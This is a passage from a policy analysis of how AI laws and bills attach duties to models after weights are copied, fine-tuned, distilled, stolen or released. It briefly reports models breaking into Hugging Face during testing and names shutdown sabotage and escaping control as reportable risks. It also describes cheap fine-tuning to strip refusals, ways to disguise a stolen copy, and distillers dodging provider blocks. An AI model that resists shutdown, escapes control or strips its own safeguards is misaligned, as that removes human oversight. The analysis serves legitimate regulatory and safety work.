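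A third test covers any model that can reach b, the level of dangerous capability that the limit concerns. This test is closest to the purpose of a safety law, but it doesn't establish whose model it is. If two companies independently train models above b, those are two separate dangerous models, and neither company should be responsible for the other's. The test also depends on measuring capability accurately, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a score can depend on the harness.

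| Case | Descent | Behaviour | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same model | Same in the same environment | Same |
| 4-bit copy | Same model | Nearly the same | Usually the same |
| Fine-tuned copy without refusals | Same model | Same except on dangerous prompts | At least the same, and easier to reach |
| Copy pruned into a narrow tool | Same model, though harmless | Different | Mostly gone |
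| Merge | Version of both parents | May resemble either | Needs its own test |
| Distilled model | Unrelated, though possibly as dangerous | Often similar | May match the teacher's |
| Independent rival | Unrelated | Sometimes similar | May match, though nobody copied anything |

The tests work better together, with capability used to determine whether a limit applies and descent used to help determine who is responsible. The artifact bound already uses descent this way, since a developer who promises this bound is responsible only for versions that someone can make from w within the budget c.

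Lawyers face a related problem with AI agents, which can copy, split and merge. *How to Count AIs*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents into stable units. Thin identification may be enough for a court that only wants to know who ran a harmful model, but a limit on the model requires something more like thick identification because it is meant to apply before anyone has done any harm.

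### Tracing descent

People who modify a model can state which model they started from, and a developer can sign the hash of each official version so that others can check the claim. If they are dishonest about the origin, an investigator has to compare the models themselves to trace it.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can treat matching blocks as long lists of numbers, u and v, and calculate their cosine similarity,

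cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two unrelated blocks of 4,096 × 4,096 roughly random weights, the typical size of the result is about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. If fine-tuning shifts a block by 5% of its length in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the original is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. A rounding error of 10% would still leave 0.995. Even an equal merge of two unrelated blocks of the same length would score 0.71 against each parent.

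A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals barely changes its weights. After ordinary modification, it is therefore still easy to tell from the weights which model a version came from, which is useful when its behavior has changed.

A deliberately disguised copy is harder to identify. A model's internal units have no natural order, so a thief can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. A simple comparison of the weights then shows a similarity of about zero. The investigator can run the same texts through both models, pair up the units that react alike, and then compare the weights. A thief with more money can retrain some layers from scratch, but the remaining layers may still reveal the model's origin. Hiding that origin completely becomes more expensive as the thief tries to keep more of the model.

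If the suspect model runs on someone else's server, the investigator sees only its answers. A developer can prepare for this by training the model to give fixed replies to secret phrases. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right reply to each phrase, its chance of getting five out of five is 1 in 10¹⁵. Matching replies are therefore convincing evidence that the suspect model came from the developer's. But further fine-tuning or merging can make the model less likely to give these replies, and an operator who discovers the phrases can filter them out.

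Without planted marks, the investigator can check whether the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. Suppose unrelated models choose the same next word as the parent on 50% of test prompts, and the suspect does so on 60% of 1,000 prompts. That is more than six standard errors above the baseline, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the suspect may have learned from the parent's answers, or from the same documents, rather than started from its weights, so the agreement is a good reason to investigate but weaker evidence of descent.

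### Where the legal thresholds lie

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether a changed model counts as the same model depends partly on who changed it. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Anything the provider does to the model after its large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Someone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

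The Commission's indicative criterion is whether a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

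A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations. If such a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, someone who modifies it with 10²⁵ stays below the threshold when the original figure is known, but uses three times the threshold when the developer has kept the figure secret and nobody can estimate it.

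California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold: fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That amount of compute is 30% of the original for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the European threshold of one third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷. The original developer would also have had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, did not cause critical harm.

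The two American measures that followed instead count the total computing used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's amended text of New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same formula.

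The wording leaves it unclear whether a company that modifies another company's model must count the compute from the original training run. If it must, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model even slightly has trained a frontier model. Almost no company that modifies a frontier model would meet that definition if each counted only its own compute. The broad reading is better for tracking a model through a chain of owners, because under the narrow one, five companies in a row could each add 30% of the original compute without any of them crossing a one-third threshold.

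The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights as the developer of the resulting model, however little computing they use. Every model altered this way therefore has a developer, but many of these developers would be students and small businesses that no regulator has time to supervise.

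### A modification of 0.01%

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights. Someone else then removes the safeguards by fine-tuning it with 10²² operations, 0.01% as many. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the fine-tuning takes about 7,000 chip-hours and costs around $21,000 at $3 per hour. Cheaper attacks exist, but this one is large enough to look like a serious project.

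The result is a version of the company's model by descent, which a comparison of the weights would easily show. It behaves like the same model on almost every prompt except the dangerous ones. Its capabilities make it at least as dangerous as the original, and it is much easier to misuse.

Under the European criterion, the modifier would have to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to become a provider. They used about one 3,300th of that, so they would normally have no obligations as a model provider. A regulator could object that the one-third figure is only indicative, and that removing all safeguards meets the underlying test because it significantly changes the systemic risk. That argument seems reasonable, but a modifier who relied on the published number would have a good answer.

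The original company still has duties, since 10²⁶ operations is well above the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The European Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including a 0.01% fine-tune that removes refusals. On this reading, the original provider's risk assessment would have to cover a very large budget c, hundreds of times the share that the best published safeguard has withstood. But a duty to assess and reduce a risk is much weaker than a guarantee that nobody can remove the safeguards.

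SB 1047 would have left the original company responsible for taking reasonable care over derivatives and would not have made the modifier a developer. Its wording was awkward, because the clause on smaller fine-tunes also mentioned a cost above $10 million. Read literally, the clause could have excluded a $21,000 modification from the definition of a derivative, though unmodified copies would still have been covered.

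Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the compute for the original run and the modification adds up to 1.0001 × 10²⁶. The threshold is "greater than" 10²⁶, so if the original run used exactly 10²⁶, the modification that strips out the safeguards would turn the model into a frontier model. If the original run were slightly larger, both versions would be frontier models. On the broad reading, the modifier is also a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to large frontier developers, which have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A big technology company that made this modification might therefore have to publish a framework, but a hobbyist would not.

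The bill separately defines "substantial modification" to cover significant changes in how a model is deployed that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and enabling a new fine-tuning capability. The original company would therefore have to reassess the risk when it releases the weights, before anyone else has modified the model.

The amended RAISE Act gives a similar result with a different size threshold. It defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Ball clearly treats whoever modifies a model as its developer, but requires a safety framework only from developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years.

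| Rule | Original company | Hobbyist who removes the safeguards | Large AI company that does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third criterion | Must assess and reduce systemic risk | Normally owes nothing as a provider | Normally owes nothing as provider of this version |
| SB 1047 threshold | Reasonable care over derivatives, with doubt about cheap fine-tunes | Not a developer of the version | Not a developer of the version |
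| Added computing in the FRONTIER and RAISE Acts | Safety framework, if large enough | No framework duty | Framework duty on the broad reading |
| Fine-tuner as developer in Ball's draft | Safety framework, if it spends enough | Developer, but no framework duty | Developer with a framework duty |

None of these rules reliably places a strict duty on someone who controls the hobbyist's version. Lowering the compute threshold to 0.01% wouldn't solve this, because some modifiers edit the weights without any training. It would also regulate many harmless fine-tuners as developers. A rule based on the change itself, such as one covering anyone who knowingly removes safeguards against mass-casualty weapons, would fit the example better, though a regulator would still have to find the modifier.

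### Distillation

All of the thresholds above work badly for distillation. For a student model with 100 billion parameters, pretraining on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6PD formula, and training on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers adds only 6 × 10²¹. The total is about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ threshold, however much computing went into the teacher. The European guidelines also let a developer leave out the computing used to train the teacher. The developer must count the computing that generated the answers if they aren't public, but that is a small amount.

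European law can also cover such a student based on its capabilities. A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model as equivalent even if training it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This test applies even when the student's and teacher's weights have no common origin. But the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a student that matches last year's teacher may still be able to help with the same weapon even though it is no longer among the most advanced models.

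New York's original RAISE Act covered models that developers trained from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act defined distillation as using supervised learning and a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller model (the student) with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition would have excluded a student as large as its teacher, and perhaps one trained mainly through reinforcement learning. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment removed the distillation clause before the law took effect, so from January 2027 New York will count a student's own training, but not its teacher's, when determining whether the law covers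 the student.

By then, distillation had become a diplomatic issue. Lawfare reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. That is few enough that a quota on each account might not stop them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the campaigns can also strip away guardrails.

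The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used a grey market of proxies, called transfer stations, to hide where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

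The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. A few billion well-chosen examples of reasoning or programming could matter a lot in the later stages of training, even though their volume is small compared with the trillions of tokens now used to pretrain leading models. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Under New York's original clause, that figure would have been barely above the $5 million threshold.

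The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the sources. R1 came out early that year. The agencies may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, in which case the names R1 and V3 don't each identify a single set of weights. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published the model's weights for anyone to use.

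A more recent allegation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If so, Fable's filters probably limited what Kimi K3 could learn directly about weapons, since Moonshot couldn't train on blocked answers. The filters would have had less effect on its general programming skill. They didn't come with the data, so any refusals in Kimi K3 depend on how Moonshot trained it. A list of what a company extracted doesn't show how much of the student model's ability came from the teacher model. To find out, researchers would have to train the student again without that data.

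The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can limit the depth of reasoning in their answers or quietly redirect suspects to weaker models. These measures all limit the teacher's deployment, and they no longer affect the student once it has learned enough. A developer can also bias its model's word choices to leave statistical traces in students, but paraphrasing the answers before training can weaken those traces.

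Just Security argues that the US government should respond to distillation with existing legal authorities, escalating in phases. These measures could punish a company for how it obtained the training data, and a court would not have to decide whether the student is the same model as its teacher. They would not limit the student model itself.

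## What laws and bills attach their duties to

Every legal limit on AI places a duty on a person or company, because a model can't obey a law. Lawmakers can assign that duty to whoever runs the model, supplies the system around it, released it, or holds a copy of its weights. The choice makes little difference while one company does all of these things, but after the weights have left that company, it determines whether anyone still has a duty and whether they could carry it out.

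This section covers three 2026 bills in the US Congress, a European statute, a vetoed Californian bill, a campaign group's proposal and two episodes of export control. None of the three congressional bills had become law by the start of December 2026. They will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, but their sponsors can introduce them again.

### The duty to be able to switch it off

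Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The Office of Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes it as a duty on "developers of the most powerful AI systems". The text of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a somewhat different group. A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets all of these conditions:

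- It operates the technology, or a system that includes it.
- It offers the technology to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The technology itself must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices.

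The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down. After a serious incident, DHS could order a company to use these powers. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million per day. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Under the bill, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

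Only a host has these powers, so the bill is a very poor fit for a company that publishes weights. A company that only posts a file for download hardly "operates" the model, except perhaps in testing. Courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, so "other similar mechanism" probably doesn't cover downloads. The listed items, an interface and a hosted service, both leave the model on the operator's machines, whereas a download puts a copy on the user's. A free download also brings in no direct revenue, so the publisher would probably not meet the $500 million test.

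A company that publishes its weights and also sells access to the same model must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" from running. If the technology is the model, this includes every downloaded copy, which the company can't stop, so a large host could not legally publish its weights. If the technology is the service, the company only has to control its own servers. The second reading seems more likely because the other required powers concern users and accounts. But DHS could settle the question either way when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year. One factor it must consider is how companies make the weights available.

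A thief would almost never meet the three conditions. The victim would still have to maintain a kill switch, but it would not have to cover the machines the thief is using. The bill's list of reportable incidents includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission and a model sabotaging a shutdown. It does not include ordinary theft of the weights by a person, even though the switch could not then shut down the stolen copy.

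The revenue test creates another gap for open models. Suppose ten independent hosts each earn $100 million from the same downloaded model. Together they earn $1 billion, but the bill covers none of them. The bill also leaves out a bank that runs a licensed model in its own data centre for its own staff, because the bank doesn't offer the model to anyone else. If the developer had tied the weights to approved hardware, it could stop the bank's copy by withholding the key, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to keep that ability.

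Legal duties may also not apply to models that never leave their developer. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and that one of them was unreleased. At the end of November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress.

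California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. The bill's author added this limit after open-source developers objected that they couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers. A developer that lost control of its weights would therefore have had no duty to shut down the lost copies, though it would still have had a separate duty of reasonable care over derivatives.

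SB 1047 also required the owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The cluster's owner could then have stopped someone from running a stolen model there, even if the owner had no part in making the model, but the requirement wouldn't have stopped a thief from running it on a few chips of their own.

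### Systems and models in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. According to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start), a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act's distinction is close to the one between a deployment and the weights it runs.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mostly concern how people build and use a particular product. The supplier must design the system so that a person can oversee it and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The business that uses it must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control. Anyone who takes a model's weights and builds a new recruitment tool for the European market becomes responsible for that tool, including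 its stop button. These rules are no use against a criminal who uses a copy of the same weights to write malware, because he has not built a recruitment tool.

The Act's duties for models fall on the provider and have applied to new models since August 2025. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market, as does offering it through a hosted service. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Open-source models are exempt from some duties unless they carry systemic risk.

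The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can comply by turning off a hosted model, but if it has published the model, it can only ask everyone else to delete their copies. Recalls, which come from product law, work tolerably well for cars because each owner has one car and wants it to be safe, but someone who downloaded a model because it was easy to misuse has no such reason to cooperate.

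The EU's voluntary code of practice handles release more carefully. Its signatories promise safeguards that suit how they distribute the model and can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. On a natural reading, a company that hosts its model can count its filters as safeguards, while one that publishes the weights has to rely mostly on safeguards in the weights themselves. This comes close to requiring an artifact bound. However, the code doesn't specify what resources the attacker is assumed to have, so a signatory could claim success after withstanding only a weak attack.

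The code's security promises end when the developer publishes the weights, since there is no longer anything to steal. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. This is reasonable for each developer individually, but one company's open release can relieve others of the duty to guard their weaker models. If someone steals protected weights, the signatory promises to report the breach within five days, but doesn't promise to recover the weights.

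### Release and theft in the FRONTIER Act

The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives attaches most of its duties to the developer and to particular events, including release and theft. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes giving a model to others to modify or copy, so posting the weights counts as deployment. By the time it releases a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk.

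The bill treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, so a company that has sold access to a model for a year must publish a new report if it then decides to release the weights. This is a sensible time to impose a duty because it is the developer's last chance to decide against release. Afterward, the bill requires little of the developer regarding the downloaded copies, and even its security provision covers only "nonpublic" weights.

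The federal bill counts theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" whether or not anyone has been harmed. The developer must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts such theft as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The federal rule is much more useful because it might let the government warn likely targets or find the thief before he causes harm. But even a prompt report does not restore any limit on the stolen copy.

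The bill goes furthest in its section on emergencies, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's use or distribution of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also cover versions that anyone made by fine-tuning, compressing, pruning or merging the model. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so the developer couldn't use distillation to get around the order.

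The order would bind far fewer people than this suggests. It applies to the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The wording resembles the federal court rule on injunctions, which judges have long interpreted as not binding outsiders who act independently. A hobbyist who downloaded the weights last year and fine-tuned them has no connection to the developer's current activities, so the order could cover his version of the model without placing any duty on him. The same is true of someone who stole the weights, or a company that hosts the model without the developer's help.

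A buyer who acquires the developer, or takes over its rights in the model, would probably have to obey as a successor or assign. A large developer would also have to renew its disclosure statement by the day it transferred ownership of a frontier model, so the government would at least learn about the sale. It is less clear whether an ordinary customer with an on-premises copy would have to obey. The customer might count as participating if the developer kept supplying updates or keys, but perhaps not if the customer ran the model entirely on its own.

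The orders are also temporary. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. That would give a company enough time to repair a hosted service, but anyone the order didn't bind could keep using the model throughout.

The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer that received a shutdown order from DHS could argue that only the Commerce Department had the power to issue it.

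Anthropic has privately circulated a bill that would make it harder to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the halt. The judge could do this only if there were a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Anthropic has an interest in making such orders difficult to obtain, though requiring a judge's approval would also protect developers from a politically motivated shutdown.

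In September, the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it to expand incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without him. She published an outline on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet released new text.

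### A ban that counts possible modifications

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter law. Sanders's office announced the planned bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The two lawmakers introduced it in the Senate on September 23 and in the House on September 24, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

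Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. This definition is unusual because it covers capabilities that a system doesn't show today. A developer couldn't comply just by training the model to hide its best abilities if someone else could easily bring them out again.

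This phrase comes closer to an artifact bound than anything else in these texts. The limit b is human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, and the budget c is whatever counts as easy. A regulator would have to turn "easily" into a number. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and someone could push it over the limit by spending $50,000. The model would be legal if "easily" meant for less than $1,000, but illegal if it meant for less than 1% of the training cost, or $1 million. The regulator would also have to decide whether adding a better harness counts as modifying the system. If it doesn't, a developer could get a model certified in a harness that limits its abilities.

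The ban's main limit, superintelligence, is also very high, and a model that helped a novice make a known chemical weapon might be nowhere near it. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also prohibit specific dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. A new federal agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

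The House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until that agency had staff and rules in place. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. Read literally, this would cover both a hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a large downloaded model and a hospital that fine-tunes the same model to summarise its notes. The compute thresholds for modified models mostly don't cover such hobbyists. Someone running a model that was already public could apparently continue.

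Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could force an offending company to dissolve. These penalties might well deter an American business, but they would have less effect on an anonymous user or a foreign laboratory. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

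### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's proposed regulator would control advanced AI at several stages. Besides its outright prohibitions, including the one on unbounded AIs, ControlAI proposes three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who plan to use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | Plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut down systems whose risk is unacceptable |
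| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second | Tracking the hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Keeping modifications within the safety rules; automatic approval if capabilities don't rise significantly |

The thresholds for the training and compute licences fit together well. A data centre just below the compute threshold would need

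10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds,

or a little over three years at full speed, to reach the training threshold. It would therefore be difficult to train a large model in a single unlicensed data centre.

Running a finished model takes much less computing power. An NVIDIA H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so about 100 of them reach the threshold. Sixteen can hold a trillion-parameter model, and together they reach only about a sixth of the threshold. Someone who stole such a model could therefore run it without a compute licence, and wouldn't need a training licence because the model is already trained.

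The application licence comes closest to following the model, since it applies to people other than the original developer. But the condition for automatic approval concerns capabilities, which often stay about the same when someone removes a model's refusals. A regulator that applied the condition literally would have to approve a version of the model that answers questions about nerve agents. The prohibition on unbounded AIs could still block that version if the regulator demanded a safety case for each modified version. A regulator could close this gap fairly easily by making approval depend on safeguards as well as capabilities.

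ControlAI has published this as a policy proposal, not a bill. The current US administration has rejected its central idea. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

### Controls on the file

Export law can tie its duties to an item more closely than the other texts do. American rules generally still apply to a controlled item after it leaves the country, so a buyer in one country may need permission to send it to another. The rules also forbid people to buy, use or pass on an item they know was exported illegally. For a stolen file, these rules bind the thief and anyone who knowingly gets a copy from him.

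In January 2025, the Commerce Department applied this system to model weights for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. An open release anywhere could therefore end American export controls on weaker closed models. Europe's code of practice similarly exempts models weaker than the best open ones from its security commitments.

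Even for the weights it covered, the rule limited where they could go and who could have them, but not what the model could do. A company in an approved country could have removed the model's refusals without moving the weights. A leak would also have raised the question of whether a stolen model shared on BitTorrent counted as published.

Nobody found out how well the rule would work, because in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

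The department used export controls again in June 2026, this time on two named products. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. When the government learned of this, it restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

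The government used export law, but the controls worked like a kill switch because Anthropic still had custody of the weights and could turn off its own service. If someone had already stolen the weights, the suspension would have cut off Anthropic's paying customers but not the thief. Such a restriction can also be blunt. In this case, American users lost access because of a rule that didn't apply to them.

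The government can also use export controls on chips to make a stolen or copied model harder to run. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Lau and colleagues describe such rentals as having been a loophole in the controls, and report that the latest draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Such rules bind the companies that own or sell the chips, which are easier to find than copies of a file. They would do little against a model small enough to run on unrestricted hardware.

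### Private licences

A developer can use a licence to set terms for people whom no AI statute covers. Some licences for open models forbid particular uses and require anyone who passes the model on, or publishes a modified version, to include the same restrictions. In principle, the limits then bind each later user of the weights. Other open licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, permit almost any use.

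A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't bind someone who steals a model's weights or downloads a stolen copy. If a customer's employee leaks the weights, the developer can sue the customer for breaking its promise to protect them, but the contract gives the developer no direct claim against strangers who download them.

Copyright could cover people who never accepted a model's licence, because anyone who copies a protected work without a licence infringes it, even if they have never seen the terms. But it is uncertain whether weights qualify for copyright in the United States, where the law requires a human author. People choose the training data and design the process, but a program sets the individual numbers. Meta relied on copyright when it had copies of LLaMA taken down from GitHub, but a takedown does not settle whether weights are protected. If they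 are not, someone who never accepted the licence may not need one to copy them.

Trade secret law also lets a developer sue some strangers: those who acquire its secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone stole it. This works best soon after a theft, when few people have the file. Once enough people have downloaded it, a court may decide no secret is left to protect. A developer that publishes its own weights gives up this claim.

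Resale causes fewer problems because a company that buys a licence from another customer normally takes on its terms, if the developer allows the transfer at all. When a developer goes out of business, whoever buys its assets can enforce the licences it granted but may choose not to, so a use restriction in a private licence depends on the current owner's willingness to sue.

The developer also decides what the licence forbids. It can waive the terms for a favoured customer or drop them from the next version, and the public usually can't sue to enforce them.

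### The duties compared

The table shows where these laws and bills stood at the start of December 2026. "Developer" means the original developer, and the last two columns cover copies outside its control.

| Text and status | What the duty attaches to | After theft | After open release or resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: in committee | A large operator's service | Victim must still be able to stop its own service; thief almost never covered | Large hosts covered separately; a company that only publishes weights probably not |
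| SB 1047 shutdown duty: vetoed in 2024 | Models the developer controls; large computing clusters | No duty to shut down the stolen copy; a large cluster might have to | Developer need not shut down copies it doesn't control |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: in force, duties phased in | A product and its use | A new supplier or business user has its own duties | Same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: in force | The model when it enters the market, and its provider | Provider must report serious incidents | Provider must assess and reduce systemic risk; recall depends on holders' cooperation |
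| EU code of practice: voluntary | The signatory's model and release strategy | Report within five days | Safeguards must suit the release; security promises end on publication |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties: in committee, under revision | The developer, at release and after incidents | Report within 72 hours | New risk report at release; large developers must update their disclosure on a sale |
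| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders: same bill | The model and its derivatives, through the developer and those connected to it | Thief not bound unless acting with the developer | Successors bound; independent users and hosts not |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: in committee | Prohibited capabilities, including those that are easy to add | Ban still applies, if authorities can find the holder | Ban still applies; no fine-tuning of large models during the pause |
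| ControlAI's licences: proposal | Training runs, large data centres and applications | A thief with few chips needs no compute licence | Developers of applications need a licence, often with automatic approval |
| Export rule on weights: abandoned in May 2025 | The file, across borders and owners | Knowing recipients also covered | Published weights exempt; transfer abroad might need a licence |
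| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: lifted in June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two named models | No practical effect on a stolen copy | Anthropic had not published the weights |
| Private licence: depends on the contract | The people who accept the terms | Thief has no contract; copyright or trade secret law may help | Terms can pass to later users, but the owner must enforce them |

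## Whether a legal limit must follow the model

Most of the current laws and bills bind the developer or a large host, and few of their duties still apply once somebody else has a copy of the weights. One argument holds that lawmakers have to close this gap by limiting the model:

1. A deployment bound covers only runs on infrastructure that its operator controls.
2. Weights will sometimes run elsewhere.
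3. A copy that runs elsewhere keeps the capability that made the limit necessary.
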